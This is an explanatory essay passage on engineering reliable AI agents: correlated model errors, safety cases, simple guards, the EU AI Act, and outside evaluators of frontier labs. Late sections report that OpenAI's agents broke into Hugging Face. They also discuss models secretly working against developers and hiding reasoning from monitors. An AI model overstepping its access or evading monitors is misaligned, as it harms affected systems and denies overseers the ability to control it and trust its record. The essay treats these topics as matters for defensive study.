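Extra checks also cause extra false alarms. If the two programs each wrongly block 1 per cent of valid claims, and mostly different ones, the airline holds up nearly 2 per cent of valid claims. A second check that misses most of what the first one misses may not be worth the extra false alarms.

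### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Some engineers had separate teams write the same program and combined the versions' outputs by vote, hoping the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in "An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming" (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs.

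Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently.

Voting would still have reduced failures about 19-fold. We calculate from the published counts that a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while at least two of three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the second figure would have been about one in a million, so anyone who multiplied the failure rates would have been far too confident.

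Knight and Leveson later examined the faults with Susan Brilliant. Sometimes the programmers had made the same logical mistake. In other cases they had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. The experiment covered one problem and student programmers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But it shows that engineers can't assume failures are independent just because separate people did the work.

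### Models that give the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even though they might seem more independent than students who read the same specification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

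Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An airline that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement comes from the test itself. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so people would also agree more often than chance predicts. The answer key may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which they all chose the same answer, and attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

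A later study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the 90.5 per cent the best model scored alone. Weak models alone are unlikely to explain the vote's low score, because 15 independent models that were each right only 70 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 95 per cent of the time.

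### Choosing a model to check the agent

These results matter whenever one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. This happened because each judge accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

When the only choices are to pay or refuse, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the airline needs to know how often both are wrong. The agreement figures above don't show this, but the airline can measure it by running both models on requests with known answers. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 10,000 requests wrong, and a clerk reviews every case where the checking model disagrees.

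| Checking model | Its own mistakes | Mistakes it shares with the agent | Agent's mistakes it catches | Right decisions it questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the agent | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Less accurate but different | 300 | 20 | 80 | 280 |

The less accurate model is the better checker if the airline can afford the clerks. It sends them 280 more cases and catches 40 more mistakes. At three minutes per case, the extra work takes 14 hours, or 21 minutes for each additional mistake caught, which is cheap if each mistake costs $400.

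Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities as if their failures were independent. A check is more likely to fail independently if it uses a different source of information, such as the booking system rather than the agent's summary of a letter.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

To rely on these checks together, the airline needs an argument that connects them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Britain, for example, made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

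A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until each is small enough for a test, a measurement or an inspection to support. It also includes an argument that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people should challenge the case and look for doubts that would defeat it, which engineers call defeaters.

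Someone has to look hard for flaws in a safety case, because the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

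### A safety case for cancellations

The airline wants the agent to cancel the wrong ticket on at most one request in a million. Showing this by testing the agent alone would take three million requests without such a mistake. A safety case can instead split the requirement between the agent and a program that compares ticket numbers before each cancellation.

| Claim | Method and evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
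|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to cancel the wrong ticket on at most one request in 10,000 | Testing: it made no such attempt in 30,000 random requests | The requests came from a quiet month |
| The ticket check misses at most one in 100 of these attempts | Monitoring: it blocked all 300 wrong cancellations in a trial | The 300 were easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes |
| The ticket check still works today | Self-test: it processes 50 known wrong cancellations every night | A new fault affects a type of ticket not among the 50 |
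| If the ticket check stops, so do cancellations | Fail-safe default: engineers switched it off and tried to cancel tickets | Someone has changed the booking software since |
| Clerks decide unfamiliar kinds of request | Mentoring: the agent passed on all 300 invented examples | A new kind of request looks like a familiar one |

The rates in the top two rows multiply to one in a million. The airline needs about 30,300 trials to support the two rates separately, instead of the three million it would need to support the combined rate directly. It can be 95 per cent confident in each rate, so it can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

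The multiplication is valid only if the ticket check's miss rate applies to the mistakes the agent actually makes. Suppose the agent makes most of its mistakes when customers type the wrong ticket number on the form. The ticket check reads the same form, so it will approve nearly all of these cancellations, and the combined rate could be close to one in 10,000. The 300 trial cases must therefore include these mistakes, which engineers may have to provoke with confusing requests.

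Changes can make the evidence out of date, so Pan and colleagues recommend listing in the case, in advance, which changes call for new tests. For the refund agent, the list should include a change to the fare rules.

### Trusting the AI as little as possible

In this case, confidence in the system depends largely on a simple program. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI systems in general, because neither testing nor study of the design can yet show that a neural network fails very rarely. They propose defence in depth, which means relying on the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, so that several layers have to fail before anyone is harmed.

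They give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. An AI system can fly it, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. Designers can also change the job to make such guards possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus with its own track doesn't need AI to recognise pedestrians.

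A guard simple enough to verify also reduces the problem of correlation, because a guard without faults stops every mistake, in easy and hard cases alike. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent confident that the ticket check has no faults, and the agent tries a wrong cancellation once in 10,000 requests. Even if a faulty check would miss all of these, the chance that the next request ends in a wrongful cancellation is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. This figure is an average, since the true rate is probably zero but has a 1 per cent chance of being as high as one in 10,000.

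When engineers can't verify a guard, they can still add a different AI system as a second opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that using different systems generally improves reliability. But they object that nobody can feasibly prove that two systems fail independently, so nobody can say how much the second one helps in a particular case.

### When only AI can judge

Many dangers have no simple guard. A program that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, which usually requires AI. A basic emergency brake helps with collisions straight ahead, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify American accidents. The refund agent has the same problem with customers' letters.

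The opposing view is that developers must assure the AI component itself, through careful training, internal safeguards and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. They accept that it is sometimes necessary, but complain that its supporters often don't realistically assess how much harm a system could do and how much confidence that harm requires.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and that the model's own good behaviour becomes more important as it gains access to more systems. The company also says it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Using several layers is sensible, but here the model's good behaviour,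 which is the hardest layer to verify, matters more as the model becomes able to do more damage.

Supporters of assuring AI directly are right that a guard can't replace a model's judgement of a letter. But the strong evidence needed about the model may not be available. The airline can instead limit the cost of a misreading. Tests can show that the agent misjudges fewer than one letter in 10,000, which is good enough for a $400 refund. A clerk should read any letter that could lead to a $20,000 refund for a large group.

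### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these methods for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Backup and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve robustness, but the article doesn't require them in every case.

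These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. An airline's refund agent probably isn't on the list, so the airline would adopt these methods by choice.

The Act places separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under these rules and under California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally.

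### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

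In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes how the process would work. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. The dissent is a good safeguard against the kind of assumption that spoiled the Nimrod's safety case, though its author would still work for the company that wants to train the model.

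The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not a model's later use. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It then proposed, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability levels. The proposal, reported on 1 December, leaves open who would enforce this requirement.

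### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can raise doubts that a company's own staff miss or would rather not mention. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to four layers of control. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, lists these as internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and sets no detailed standards for what the auditor must test.

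Anthropic has since given six employees of the evaluator METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The evaluators' independence is still in some doubt because the companies choose them.

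OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Apollo Research, for instance, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security, and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to.

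Apollo's plan resembles a small safety case. It will assess four claims about whether a model might secretly work against its developer:

- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests don't provoke it.
- Models haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, monitors could detect this.

These claims are connected. If a model can hide its reasoning from the monitors, a clean record inside the company is weaker evidence, because the monitors may have missed some attempts. To support the claim about internal use, Apollo therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning, such as records of the files the model changed.

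Evaluators' methods can share weaknesses with the systems they examine. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If those agents had the same blind spots as the ones under investigation, they could have missed the same things. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public learns about both companies.

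Even a thorough evaluation of this kind would support only part of the airline's case. Evidence that a model doesn't secretly work against its developer is of little use for estimating how often the model misreads a death certificate. The airline still has to measure that error rate itself, and its contract with the supplier should require notice before the model changes, so that the airline can measure it again in time.
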